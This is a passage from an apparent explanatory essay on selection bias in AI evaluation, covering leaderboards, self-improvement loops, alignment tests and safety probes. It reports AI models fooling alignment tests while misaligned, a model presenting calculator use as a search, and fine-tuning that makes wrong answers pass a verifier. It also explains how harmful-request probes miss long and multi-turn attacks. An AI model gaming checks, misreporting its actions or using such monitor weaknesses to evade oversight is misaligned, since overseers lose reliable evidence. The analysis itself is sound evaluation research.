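The original article had given 0.22 for a gap of 1, so the curse fades more slowly than its readers would have thought.

### Why shared questions help

The 73.8% assumes independent errors, but variants that answer the same questions tend to fail on the same hard ones. Each variant's error has a part common to all of them, which depends on how hard the 500 questions happened to be, and a part of its own. The common part raises or lowers every score together, so it cannot affect which variant wins. For equally good variants, the expected overstatement is

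κ × √(*q* / 2*n*),

where *n* is the number of questions, *q* is the share of questions that one of two variants gets right and the other gets wrong, and κ is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are variants (1.87 for 20). Independent variants with 70% accuracy disagree in this way on 42% of questions, which gives 3.8 points as before. Variants of one base model might disagree on only 10%, and the overstatement would then be 1.9 points.

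*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that image classifiers were similar enough to noticeably extend the useful life of a test set. Real progress is still possible among similar models, since two that agree on 85% of images can differ by up to 15 points in accuracy.

### How much luck is in a leaderboard score

Public leaderboards rank models by test score, so the curse applies to whichever model is at the top. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated its size on 14 benchmarks by repeating each contest on resampled tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 entries and 500 tasks, the procedure was:

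1. Draw 268 of the tasks at random, allowing repeats.
2. Rank the entries on this sample and note the winner.
3. Subtract the winner's score on all 500 tasks from its score on the sample.
4. Do this 5,000 times, average the differences, and multiply by √(268/500) to adjust for the smaller sample.

Each drawn task includes the results of all 173 entries, which preserves the tendency of similar entries to fail on the same tasks. The samples contain fewer than 500 tasks because the leading entries are nearly tied. With full-sized samples, the small gaps between them would be treated as real, although they may be due to chance.

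Two entries shared first place with 79.2%, and the procedure lowers both to 78.3%. If all 173 entries had been equally good and independent, the overstatement would have been about 4.9 points. The estimated overstatement is much smaller, at 0.9 points, because most entries are too weak to compete for first place and the leaders share many failures.

Even 0.9 points matters on this leaderboard, where seven of the 13 rises in the top score in 2025 were smaller than that. The top three entries finished first in 30.5%, 29.0% and 26.4% of the resampled contests. Xu and colleagues put 13 entries in a leading group whose order the test can't determine.

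The overstatement was larger on small tests. The largest correction, 3.9 points, was for the instruction-following part of LiveBench, which has 50 tasks. Halving the overstatement requires about four times as many tasks.

To check the method, Xu and colleagues picked each leader on half the tasks and rescored it on the other half. The leader's first score was off by an average of 2.4 points before correction and 0.7 points after it. Halving a test makes the curse about 1.4 times as large, so these errors are bigger than those of the full leaderboards. The correction covers luck in which tasks a benchmark contains, but not test questions that leaked into training data, developers who submit many models and publish only the best result, or luck in a model's particular answers.

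### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this last practice on Chatbot Arena, where a model's score depends on how often visitors prefer its replies and on the strength of its opponents. The site let some companies test several private variants and publish only the one they preferred. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta in the period before it released Llama 4. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

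They measured the benefit by submitting models themselves. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. (The paper also simulates the effect, but it gives the gain as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another, so the real submissions are better evidence.)

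LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the difference between their scores is ordinary statistical noise. This is right, and two copies are too few to show much. But publishing the higher of two noisy scores still inflates the result on average. The intervals extend about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11 if they are 95% intervals. The higher-scoring of two identical copies would then gain 6 points on average, and the highest of 27 would gain about 22, enough to pass several models.

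LMArena also says that any provider may submit as many variants as the site can handle. Equal access would make the contest fairer between companies, but the winning scores would still be too high. According to The Decoder, the operators defended testing before release as a legitimate way to find the variant that people like best. This is true when the variants differ, and part of the winner's lead is then real. A company could get this benefit by choosing a variant with the private votes and publishing a score based only on later votes.

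The rules have since become stricter. The site, now called Arena, updated its policy in April 2026, and providers must now confirm in writing that the model they tested is the one they will release. Arena removes the score if the model isn't public within two weeks. These rules ensure that a published score belongs to the released model, but a provider can follow both and still have chosen that model because it scored well by chance.

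### Loops that keep whatever scores better

Some AI systems now carry out this kind of selection on themselves. A model proposes changes to its own instructions, tests them, keeps the best one if it beats the current version, and repeats the process. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the overstatement in one round. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the proposals' true effects, *e* the standard error of each proposal's own measurement noise, and σ = √(*s*² + *e*²) the spread of the measured effects. Then

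overstatement = (1 − *s*²/σ²) × σ × κ + average shared error.

The fraction *s*²/σ² is the share of the measured spread that is real. The shared error comes from luck in the current version's score, which affects every comparison with that version. This error averages zero on a fresh test. If the proposals are all equally good, *s* is zero and the formula reduces to κ × *e*, as in the example with 20 variants.

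Take four proposals (κ = 1.03) whose true effects have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, with noise typical of Hu and Tang's tasks:

| | 16 questions | 256 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in each measurement (*e*) | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| Best proposal's measured lead over the average | 7.1 | 4.4 |
| Its real lead | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| Overstatement | 4.7 | 0.5 |

The smaller test reports the larger lead, although the proposal it selects is worse on average.

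A loop's record is even more misleading, because it contains only the changes the loop accepted. Suppose a change makes the system 5 points worse and the measurement has a standard error of 5 points. The loop will accept the change 16% of the time and, in those cases, record an average measured gain of 2.6 points. In Hu and Tang's detailed runs, at most 39% of the proposals after the first round were real improvements, and in some settings only 4% were.

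In a follow-up pre-registered study, with hypotheses fixed in advance, small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for classifying questions (the TREC dataset), sorting banking requests (Banking77) and solving GSM8K problems. Each loop reused one set of selection questions, and a separate set of 600 questions measured true accuracy. The final score exceeded true accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

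The formula predicted the average overstatement of changes accepted in the first round almost exactly (9.0 points against a measured 9.1 with 16 questions), but it was wrong by up to six points in individual settings. It no longer strictly applies after that round because the test is reused and the current version keeps a score raised by luck, which a better proposal may fail to beat.

Loops that started from good instructions had the least to gain, and their reported gains were the most misleading. With 16 questions, the reported gains for the newer model Qwen3.5-4B were 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, but its true accuracy fell 2.2 points on TREC and did not change on Banking77. Validation scores also overstated the gains from GEPA, a widely used program that improves prompts. With 16 validation questions, its reported gain on Banking77 was 18.8 points, but the true gain was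 1.2.

A small selection set doesn't always produce a worse system. On TREC, the Qwen2.5 loops gained 6 to 10 points more with 256 questions than with 16. But GEPA's real gains did not grow with a larger set, because smaller tests let it try about ten times as many prompts within the same budget.

### A fresh test, shrinkage and disclosure

The simplest remedy is to choose the winner on one set of questions and score it on another. The second score is unbiased however many variants the developer tried. Hu and Tang scored the starting and final versions on 64 unused questions, which increased the loop's testing by a tenth. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. The remaining error is sampling noise, and detecting gains of a few points would take several hundred questions. A fresh set also works only once, because a developer who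 dislikes the result and tests the second-best variant on the same set has begun selecting on that set too.

*Shrinkage* needs no new questions. Smith and Winkler propose Bayesian methods that move each estimate towards what was plausible before the test. In the simplest version,

adjusted score = average score + (*s*²/σ²) × (score − average score).

The developer can estimate *s*² by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the scores. Suppose the 20 variants average 70%, their scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and the noise in each score is independent with a standard deviation of 2.05 points. Then *s*² is 6.25 − 4.20 = 2.05, so about a third of the variance comes from real differences between the variants, and the formula lowers a top score of 75% to 71.6%. If the scores had a standard deviation of only 2.05 points, noise would account for all the variation, and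 the formula would move every score to 70%.

Shrinkage corrects the reported number but doesn't change the order if all the scores are equally noisy. It also can't remove errors that all the variants share. Across 151 of Hu and Tang's runs, it nearly eliminated the average overstatement, but errors of between −8.5 and +5.8 points remained in individual settings. A rule that used such estimates to decide what to keep ended 2.1 points below one that kept whatever scored better, although that difference could be due to chance.

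Neither remedy is available to an outsider who sees only the winning score. A customer told that a model scored 73.8% on 500 questions can't tell whether it was the only variant or the best of 20. If the customer knew that 20 had been tried, they could at least calculate that luck alone might add 3.8 points. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit each provider to perhaps three variants at a time. The full set of scores is more useful than the count because it lets a reader estimate how much the variants really differed.

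### Discarding models that fail

Sometimes a developer needs to know only whether a model is acceptable. An argument that alignment researchers have debated since 2025 concerns tests of this kind. A model is *aligned* if it pursues the goals its developers intend, and the argument has three premises:

- The developers have a list of training ideas, and a randomly chosen idea produces an aligned model 10% of the time.
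- They have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail.
- The test is easy to fool. Any misaligned model that fails it could pass after a small change to its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while remaining misaligned.

One way to use the test is to add a penalty for failing the test to the training objective. A small change can make a misaligned model pass, so training will probably make that change instead of making the model aligned. Almost every model then passes, so the chance that a passing model is aligned stays near 10%. This half of the argument is a judgement about how training behaves, which no calculation can settle.

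The other way is to keep the test out of training, apply it to the finished model, discard any model that fails and start again with another idea. Of every 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones pass and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. This is the precision ceiling from the section on pass/fail checks, with models in place of candidate answers, so the 50% chance doesn't fall as the developers discard more models. On average they would need to train 5.6 models to get one that passes.

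A spelling test shows the same contrast. Marks on a surprise test of twenty words show which students can spell, but if the teacher hands out the words a week earlier, nearly everyone passes and the marks show very little about who can spell.

The 50% figure also depends on each attempt being an independent draw, the pass mark being fixed, and the test's error rates staying the same from one attempt to the next.

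### What repeated failure reveals

The training ideas are unlikely to be independent, because they come from the same community of researchers and address the same problem, which may be easy or hard. Suppose we are equally likely to be in an easy world, where half of all ideas work, or a hard world, where 1% do. The test is still 90% accurate both ways.

In the easy world, 50% of models pass and 90% of those are aligned. In the hard world, 10.8% pass and 8.3% of those are aligned. If the first model passes, the developers are probably in the easy world, and the chance that the model is aligned is

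(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.9) / (0.5 + 0.108) = 0.459 / 0.608 = 75%.

Suppose five models fail before one passes. The probability of five failures in a row is 0.5⁵, or 3%, in the easy world and 0.892⁵, or 56%, in the hard one. Weighting the two worlds by these probabilities lowers the chance of alignment to 25%.

| Failures before the first pass | 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the passing model is aligned | 75% | 57% | 25% | 9% |

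Developers who treated the attempts as independent, each with the average success rate of 25.5%, would calculate 75% in every column. The test result is the same in each case, and only the number of earlier failures differs. Anyone who relies on a passing model therefore needs to know how many others failed, just as a customer needs to know how many variants were tested to get a top score.

The failures also help the developers, who can drop an idea if several models based on it fail. This is better than continuing to draw at random from a list that includes that idea.

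### A pass mark or the highest score

The 50% figure also requires the developers to accept the first model that reaches a fixed score. They might prefer to train many models and keep the highest scorer, since a higher score looks like stronger evidence. Whether it is stronger depends on the same comparison of upper tails that determines which answer a reward model selects.

As an invented example, let aligned models score 80 on average with a standard deviation of 5, and misaligned models score 54 on average with a standard deviation of 15. A pass mark of 73.5 then accepts about 90% of the aligned models and 10% of the misaligned ones. If one model in ten is aligned, integrating numerically gives these results:

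| Models trained | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model to pass is aligned | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| Highest scorer is aligned | 46% | 33% | 3% |

The first row counts only cases in which some model passes. In the second row, misaligned models win more often as the number of models grows because their scores vary more. If both groups had the same standard deviation and aligned models still scored higher on average, a higher score would always be stronger evidence of alignment, and keeping the highest scorer would be the better policy. The developers can't tell which case they are in from the 90% figures alone. A developer could easily compare a thousand checkpoints and settings, though nobody will train a thousand large models for this purpose.

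### Objections and replies

Critics say the argument's numbers are too optimistic. If only 1% of ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance of alignment from 1% to 2%. Defenders accept this but reply that several decent tests could together be as informative as one very good one. With two independent tests, each 90% accurate, passing both would raise the chance of alignment from 1% to 45%. But developers would have to train 56 models on average to find one that passed both, which nobody could afford with the largest models. Two tests that rely on similar evidence would also tend to pass the same misaligned models, much as Kohli's nine judges gave only about two independent votes.

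The 90% accuracy is doubtful. If the test passed 30% of misaligned models instead of 10%, a model that passed in the original example would have a 25% chance of being aligned. Measuring this pass rate requires models already known to be misaligned, and their failures may be easier to detect than those of a future model. In 2026, a researcher at Redwood Research was unsure whether current techniques alone could reliably catch a misaligned frontier model about a year later.

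Another objection is that developers use earlier results to decide what to try next, rather than drawing ideas at random until one passes, so their search gradually adapts to the test. Defenders reply that this is much weaker pressure than training, which adjusts every parameter to improve the score, and that machine-learning researchers have long reused validation sets with only modest harm. Hu and Tang's results support the reply only for large tests. With 256 questions, reuse inflated scores by a few points, but with 16 it made useless changes look like large improvements. An alignment test made up of a few elaborate scenarios is closer to the 16-question test.

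The most far-reaching objection is that keeping the test out of training isn't always better. As with candidate answers, a pass multiplies the odds that a model is aligned by a ratio, the pass rate of aligned models divided by that of misaligned ones. In the original example, odds of 1 to 9 and a ratio of 9 give even odds. Training on the test may reduce the ratio to 1, so that a pass is no evidence of alignment. But it may also produce more aligned models, for instance if it steers a model towards honesty early in training, before the model can fake it. If it raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the developers would do better to train on the test. If the ratio fell only to 3, a share above 25% would be enough to beat even odds. Training on the test also saves money, because fewer models fail.

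This objection shows that no single approach always wins. But after training on the test, the developers can no longer use it to find out whether the share of aligned models rose to 60% or stayed at 10%, so they need another test that played no part in training.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, which discusses tools that watch a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, therefore recommends deciding in advance which measures to train on and which to keep for evaluation. Anthropic did this in a 2026 study of AI agents that devise training methods against failures such as deception. For each failure, the agents tried to improve scores on some benchmarks, while others were held out or measured general ability. The best methods also improved results on a held-out benchmark, which is good evidence as long as nobody uses the held-out scores to choose among the methods.

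## When validation results carry over to deployment

A test set that was not used to choose the winner gives an unbiased score, but only for cases like those in the set. If users send different cases, whether the score still holds depends on what has changed and whether the developer can correct for it.

### The four parts of a failure rate

The failure rate of a best-of-N system is an average over everything that can vary from one request to the next. Let P(*x*) be the probability that a user sends prompt *x*, G the probability that the generator produces a particular set of N candidates for it, and S the probability that the selector then picks candidate *i*. Let W be 1 if that candidate is wrong by the standard of correctness in force, and 0 if it is right. Then

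failure rate = Σ P(*x*) × G(*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ | *x*) × S(*i* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ) × W(*x*, *y*ᵢ),

where the sum runs over every prompt, every set of candidates and every choice. If all four parts are the same in validation and deployment, the validation result carries over, apart from sampling error. Otherwise the remedy depends on the part that differs:

| Part | Example of a mismatch | Possible correction |
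|---|---|---|
| Prompts (P) | Users send longer inputs than the testers did | Reweight the validation cases |
| Generator (G) | A new model version writes the candidates | Usually new outputs and new labels |
| Selector (S) | A different reward model makes the choice | Redo the choice, if every candidate has a label |
| Standard (W) | A software update breaks code that used to work | Relabel the stored outputs |

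Changes to the model need a section of their own, which follows this one. With the generator, selector and standard fixed, each prompt has its own failure rate *e*(*x*), and the deployment rate can be written in terms of the validation prompts:

deployment rate = Σ P(validation) × [P(deployment) / P(validation)] × *e*(*x*).

The ratio in brackets is the weight for each validation case. Few prompts occur twice, so developers group them into kinds and give every case of a kind the same weight. This works under two conditions. Every kind that occurs in deployment must also occur in validation, a condition statisticians call *overlap*, and the failure rate within each kind must be the same in both.

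### Short and long inputs

Suppose a system is right on 95% of short inputs and 70% of long ones. Short inputs make up 90% of the validation set, so validation accuracy is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%.

In deployment, 60% of inputs are long, and accuracy is

0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80%.

The system is no worse at either kind of input. A developer who knows the deployment mix can recover the 80% from the validation results by weighting each short case by 0.4/0.9 (about 0.44) and each long case by 0.6/0.1 (6). The developer can measure the mix without labels by counting how many inputs are long.

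Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 validation cases, the reweighted estimate depends mainly on the 100 long ones, and its standard error is 2.8 percentage points. With 1,000 labelled cases from deployment, the standard error would be 1.3 points.

Without the long inputs in the validation set, validation accuracy becomes 95%, and reweighting can't change that estimate because every remaining case is short. If the accuracy on long inputs is *L*, deployment accuracy is 0.38 + 0.6*L*, which could be anywhere from 38% to 98%. Collecting more short cases doesn't narrow this range.

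The second condition can fail even when long inputs are present. If "long" means ten pages in validation and a thousand pages in deployment, accuracy on long inputs might fall from 70% to 50%. Deployment accuracy would then be 68%, while the reweighted estimate would still be 80%. In general, if kind *k* makes up a share *V*ₖ of validation and *D*ₖ of deployment, with accuracies *a*ₖ and *a*′ₖ,

deployment − validation = Σ (*D*ₖ − *V*ₖ)*a*ₖ + Σ *D*ₖ(*a*′ₖ − *a*ₖ).

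Reweighting corrects the first sum, here −12.5 points, and leaves the second, −12 points, untouched.

Dividing prompts into finer kinds makes a stable failure rate within each kind more plausible, but it also leaves more kinds with no validation cases. For example, every deployment prompt has a later date than every validation prompt, so weighting on the date would leave no overlap. *Mandoline* (2021) describes a similar case, in which an irrelevant feature takes entirely different values in the two datasets. Weighting on all features gives an accuracy estimate of zero whatever the true accuracy, while ignoring the irrelevant feature solves the problem. Somebody has to judge which features matter, and a wrong judgement won't show up in the unlabelled data.

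When there are many relevant features, a classifier can estimate the weights. The method in *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) trains one to distinguish validation cases from deployment cases. With equal numbers of each, a case gets a weight of three if its estimated probability of coming from deployment is three times that of coming from validation. The method requires that any case that can occur in deployment can also occur in validation, because the weights could otherwise be infinite.

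### Changed inputs, changed proportions or changed answers

Write X for what can be observed about a case and Y for its label, such as right or wrong. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) follows a common classification of the ways in which the two can shift:

- *Covariate shift*: the inputs X change, but a given input has the same chance of each label as before.
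- *Prior probability shift*, or *label shift*: the proportions of the labels Y change, but the cases within each label look the same as before.
- *Concept shift*: the relationship between X and Y itself changes.

The short-and-long example is covariate shift. The earlier example, with a verifier that accepted 90% of right candidates and 10% of wrong ones, is label shift. On the harder task, where fewer candidates were right, the verifier accepted 11.6% of all candidates instead of 34%, and the precision ceiling was 16% instead of 79%.

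Suppose a developer validates this verifier on the easier task and then sees the pass rate fall from 34% to 11.6% in deployment. If the change is a covariate shift, with the verdict as the input, an accepted candidate is still right 79% of the time. If it is a prior probability shift, meaning a change in the label proportions, an accepted candidate is right only 16% of the time. Both explanations fit the unlabelled data perfectly. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove more generally that, without assumptions about the classifier, labelled validation data and unlabelled deployment data determine deployment accuracy only if assumptions about the shift fix the probability of each label given each input. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) likewise concludes that, in its setting,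 data alone cannot distinguish covariate shift from prior probability shift.

A few labels can. Of 20 accepted candidates, about 16 would be right under one explanation and about 3 under the other.

Concept shift may occur without any change in the inputs. If a shop shortens its returns period from 30 days to 14, customers ask the same questions and the chatbot gives the same answers, but some of those answers are now wrong. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes concept shift as hard to adapt to in general, because the relationship between inputs and correct labels has changed in an unknown way. In the shop's case, the developer knows the new policy, so relabelling the stored answers is enough.

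Several changes can also happen together. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) addresses cases where the population changes and data faults appear at the same time. It points out that most work on estimating performance assumes a stable relationship between inputs and labels. Suppose a new upload tool cuts off long documents. Reweighting predicts accuracy close to 95% because the inputs now look short, but many of them are missing the passage that contains the answer.

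Methods that need no deployment labels still rest on an assumption. Garg and colleagues' method finds a confidence threshold such that the share of validation cases above it equals validation accuracy. It then uses the share of deployment cases above that threshold to estimate deployment accuracy. The estimate is accurate only if the share above the threshold also matches accuracy in deployment. If a model is right on 80% of validation cases and 65% of deployment cases exceed the threshold, the estimate is 65%. The method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods across a range of benchmarks.

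The same calculation could greatly overestimate accuracy if applied to the reward scores of best-of-N winners. In the Gaussian example from the section on top scores, a single attempt is right half the time, so the threshold would be the median score. With 64 candidates, the winner almost always exceeds the median. The method would therefore predict an accuracy of nearly 100%, when the true figure is 50%.

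### The Gemini probe study

An *activation probe* is a small classifier whose input is a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes text. Because the model computes them anyway, a probe needs very little extra computation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to flag requests that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. With a threshold, a probe is a pass/fail check much like a verifier, though it checks users' requests instead of candidate answers.

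The training data contained 1,928 short attack requests, each under 10,000 tokens, only 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and, except in one comparison, no long inputs. The researchers set the thresholds on short inputs alone. They then tested the probes on new short and multi-turn inputs, and on long inputs of up to about a million tokens, made by surrounding a request with whole code repositories.

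| How the probe combines its token scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average (attention) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest weighted average in any 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
| Sum of the highest single-token scores (20 heads) | 9.5% | 0.0% | 20.9% | 82.1% |
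| Attention, with long inputs in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |

The plain average fails on long inputs because it dilutes harmful passages. A harmful request of 50 tokens makes up one part in 20,000 of a million-token input. An attention probe gives more weight to tokens it has learned to treat as relevant, but a million slightly relevant tokens can still outweigh 50 highly relevant ones. (Kramár and colleagues write at one point that attention probes raise too many false alarms on long inputs, but their results for the plain attention probe show no false alarms and a great many missed attacks.) The third design, which they selected for further work, averages over only ten tokens at a time and takes the highest average, so the rest of the input can't dilute a harmful passage.

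Taking a maximum has the opposite weakness, probably from the same effect as in best-of-N. The highest of a million harmless scores is usually higher than the highest of a thousand. The fourth design flagged 1.1% of harmless short coding requests but 82.1% of harmless long inputs.

These results are a real example of the validation set with no long inputs. The plain attention probe and the selected one missed similar shares of short attacks, 10.0% and 8.6%. A developer could not have predicted from those figures that the plain probe would miss 88% of long attacks and the selected one 3%. The difference also looks small in a single average. Kramár and colleagues' overall test error, which gives most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic, was 3.5% for the plain probe and 2.6% for the selected one.

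Adding long inputs to the training data also worked, but it made training 22 times as expensive. A better design worked nearly as well without them. Kramár and colleagues chose it after seeing the test results, so its scores may be slightly inflated, though the winner's curse could not produce a fall from 88% to 3%. An automated search found another design that missed only 4.8% of long attacks. But that search used some long inputs as feedback, so its result is weaker evidence that a design can handle a kind of input its developers never tried.

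The selected probe missed multi-turn attacks at about three times the rate it missed short ones, even though its training data included a few multi-turn attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a classifier, missed 13.5% of multi-turn attacks and 6.1% of long ones, but it also flagged 19.7% of harmless conversations about security. No method was best on every kind of input. The long inputs were synthetic, and real ones may hide a harmful request in ways that short windows miss.

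### Why a threshold can fail when the ranking holds

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, but the error rates at a fixed threshold also depend on their level. Suppose a detector's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is 0 for harmless prompts and 3 for harmful ones. A threshold of 1.64 then flags 5% of the harmless prompts and 91% of the harmful ones. If every score in deployment is 0.7 higher, the AUC is still 0.98, but the detector flags 17% of harmless prompts. If every score is 0.7 lower, it flags 1% of harmless prompts and 74% of harmful ones.

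*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) measured such failures in five detectors of harmful prompts, each tested on four open chat models. Four of the detectors use the model's internal signals, and the fifth measures how unusual the wording is. The researchers used 200 curated instructions from the Dolly dataset to set each threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts. They then applied the thresholds to harmless prompts from real users in two other datasets, ToxicChat and WildChat. MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's internal representation with stored examples, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the ToxicChat prompts, depending on the chat model. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded the 5% target.

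Chance explains little of this, because most combinations had false-alarm rates above about 9%, the highest rate that would be unsurprising with 200 calibration prompts. MTK also gave fewer false alarms when the researchers set its threshold on an equally small sample of real users' prompts. The test design may be part of the cause for MTK and one other detector. The harmless examples used to build these detectors included other Dolly prompts, and the Dolly prompts used for calibration scored lower than real users' prompts, which made the threshold too low.

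Setting MTK's threshold on real users' prompts brought its false-alarm rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%. But with Llama-2, its average detection rate across twelve types of harmful prompt fell from 96.5% to 57.0%, so much of the original detection had depended on allowing more false alarms. For one type, the AUC was 0.94, yet the recalibrated detector caught only 11.4% of prompts. A slightly lower threshold would have caught all of them, while raising false alarms from 5.4% to 7.6%.

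A stricter threshold doesn't guarantee success either. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tests text-similarity guardrails for AI agents. The calibrated thresholds produced no false alarms on 192 replies from each of two models. On new request templates and source formats, they flagged 15 of 192 replies from one model and 69 of 192 from the other. For the first model, the stricter threshold also cut detection of real problems from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19. The templates and formats changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

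When the ranking holds, the developer can keep the detector but needs a new threshold. *SpecGuard* (2026) recommends resetting the threshold for its own detector of models with hidden triggers. That detector's normal scores are higher on structured tasks such as mathematics than on open-ended summaries, but its AUC was still 0.87 on summaries. Retraining a detector also changes its scores, as Berlin (2026) describes in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, so the old threshold may not suit the new version.

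If every candidate's score rises by the same amount, best-of-N still selects the same candidate under the top-score rule, but more candidates can pass a verifier's cutoff or the minimum score below which the system declines to answer. For example, if a verifier accepts 90% of correct candidates and its false-accept rate rises from 5% to 27%, the precision ceiling on a task with *p* = 0.3 falls from 89% to 59%.

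### When nobody knows the deployment in advance

Developers can't fully check these conditions before release, because they can't list every kind of request users will send or know how often each will occur. They can still draw a useful conclusion if they can limit the share of unfamiliar requests. If a system is right on 92% of familiar cases, after any reweighting, and at most 5% of deployment cases are unfamiliar, its overall accuracy is between 87.4% and 92.4%. Developers can help enforce the 5% limit by rejecting inputs longer than any in validation or sending them to a person. But the bound covers only average accuracy, so it is little reassurance if one unfamiliar failure could do enormous harm.

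Kramár and colleagues tested on long inputs, a kind absent from training. Such a test shows whether a design handles that particular change, but it is much weaker evidence about other changes. Their selected probe did well on long attacks and poorly on multi-turn ones. For predicting performance on a new kind of input, the relevant sample size is the number of kinds tested, regardless of how many cases each contains.

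Recent usage data give better evidence about what users send. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI samples recent conversations, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. An automated grader counts the failures to produce a forecast, then checks that forecast against real traffic after release.

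For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They also compared this method with tests built from prompts that had caused failures before. Among 13 cases of disallowed content whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, replaying conversations predicted the direction of change in 12 and the older tests in 7. Over several releases, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, though, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same, because many of the rates hardly moved. (The researchers fixed these forecasts before looking at the outcomes, but they had updated the method after GPT-5.4's release.)

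The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. Differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behaved, caused most of the largest errors. If the simulation had been perfect, using older conversations would have put the forecasts off by a factor of at most about 2.5. In the formula at the start of this section, the simulation distorted G more than the passage of time changed P.

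The data also leave out business customers, programmers who use the API, and conversations with attached files, so the results may not hold for those uses. The sample is too small to reveal very rare failures, a limit that a later section covers.

Predictions from older data can be much less accurate for kinds of use that the data barely cover. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 with recent models to predict failure rates in current use. The predicted rates were typically within a factor of about three of the actual rates. But for six categories closely tied to agent work, which the old chats barely contain, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the other categories.

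In a *staged release*, a small share of users gets the system first, and the developer can label real cases from their use. If these users are a random sample, their results estimate the rate for everyone at that time. Volunteers may use the system quite differently, but their cases can still provide the missing overlap. In the earlier example, if 20% of the volunteers' inputs are long, accuracy is 90%. The developer can reweight the results by input length to get 80% for a full release in which 60% of inputs are long.

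A staged release can't reveal uses that appear only later, as users learn what the system can do or the developer adds new tools. Labelling a random sample of cases therefore has to continue after full release. Targeted searches can also find failures that nobody thought to list. OpenAI has had models examine conversations in which the user's mood worsened, and found that these were about twice as likely to contain violations of its rules for model behaviour. The failure rate in such conversations therefore overstates the rate across all conversations, and estimating the overall rate still takes a random sample or a correction for how the search chose its cases.

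## Validating after training or another change to the model

After fine-tuning a model, developers often judge the result with a score that has worked well so far. Even if high-scoring outputs used to be good and fine-tuning raised the scores, the outputs may not have improved, because training can also raise a score by making wrong answers look more like right ones. Higher scores establish an improvement only if fine-tuning raised them solely by improving the outputs.

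### Disguised failures

Suppose a verifier accepts 60% of a model's outputs, and 85% of the accepted outputs and 10% of the rejected ones are correct. The model's overall accuracy is then 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 10% = 55%. After fine-tuning, the verifier accepts 90% of the outputs. If 85% of accepted outputs and 10% of rejected ones are still correct, overall accuracy is now 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 10% = 77.5%.

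But fine-tuning may have changed only the presentation. Before fine-tuning, 40 of every 100 outputs failed the check. Suppose 30 of those now pass because the model has picked up a tone or format that the verifier favors. Their content is no better, and only three of the 30 are right. The other 27 are wrong but now pass the check.

| Per 100 outputs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted and right | 51 | 54 |
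| Accepted and wrong | 9 | 36 |
| Rejected and right | 4 | 1 |
| Rejected and wrong | 36 | 9 |
| Share of accepted outputs that are right | 85% | 60% |
| Share of all outputs that are right | 55% | 55% |

Fine-tuning leaves a user who takes a single output no worse off, but it hurts a user of best-of-N because the verifier now accepts 80% of wrong outputs instead of 20%. If these rates are the same on every task, the formula for selected accuracy with four candidates gives 83% before fine-tuning and 60% after it.

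The figure of 77.5% would be wrong even if the pass rate had risen purely because the outputs improved. The verifier would then still accept the same 93% of right outputs and 20% of wrong ones, and the share of outputs that are right would be

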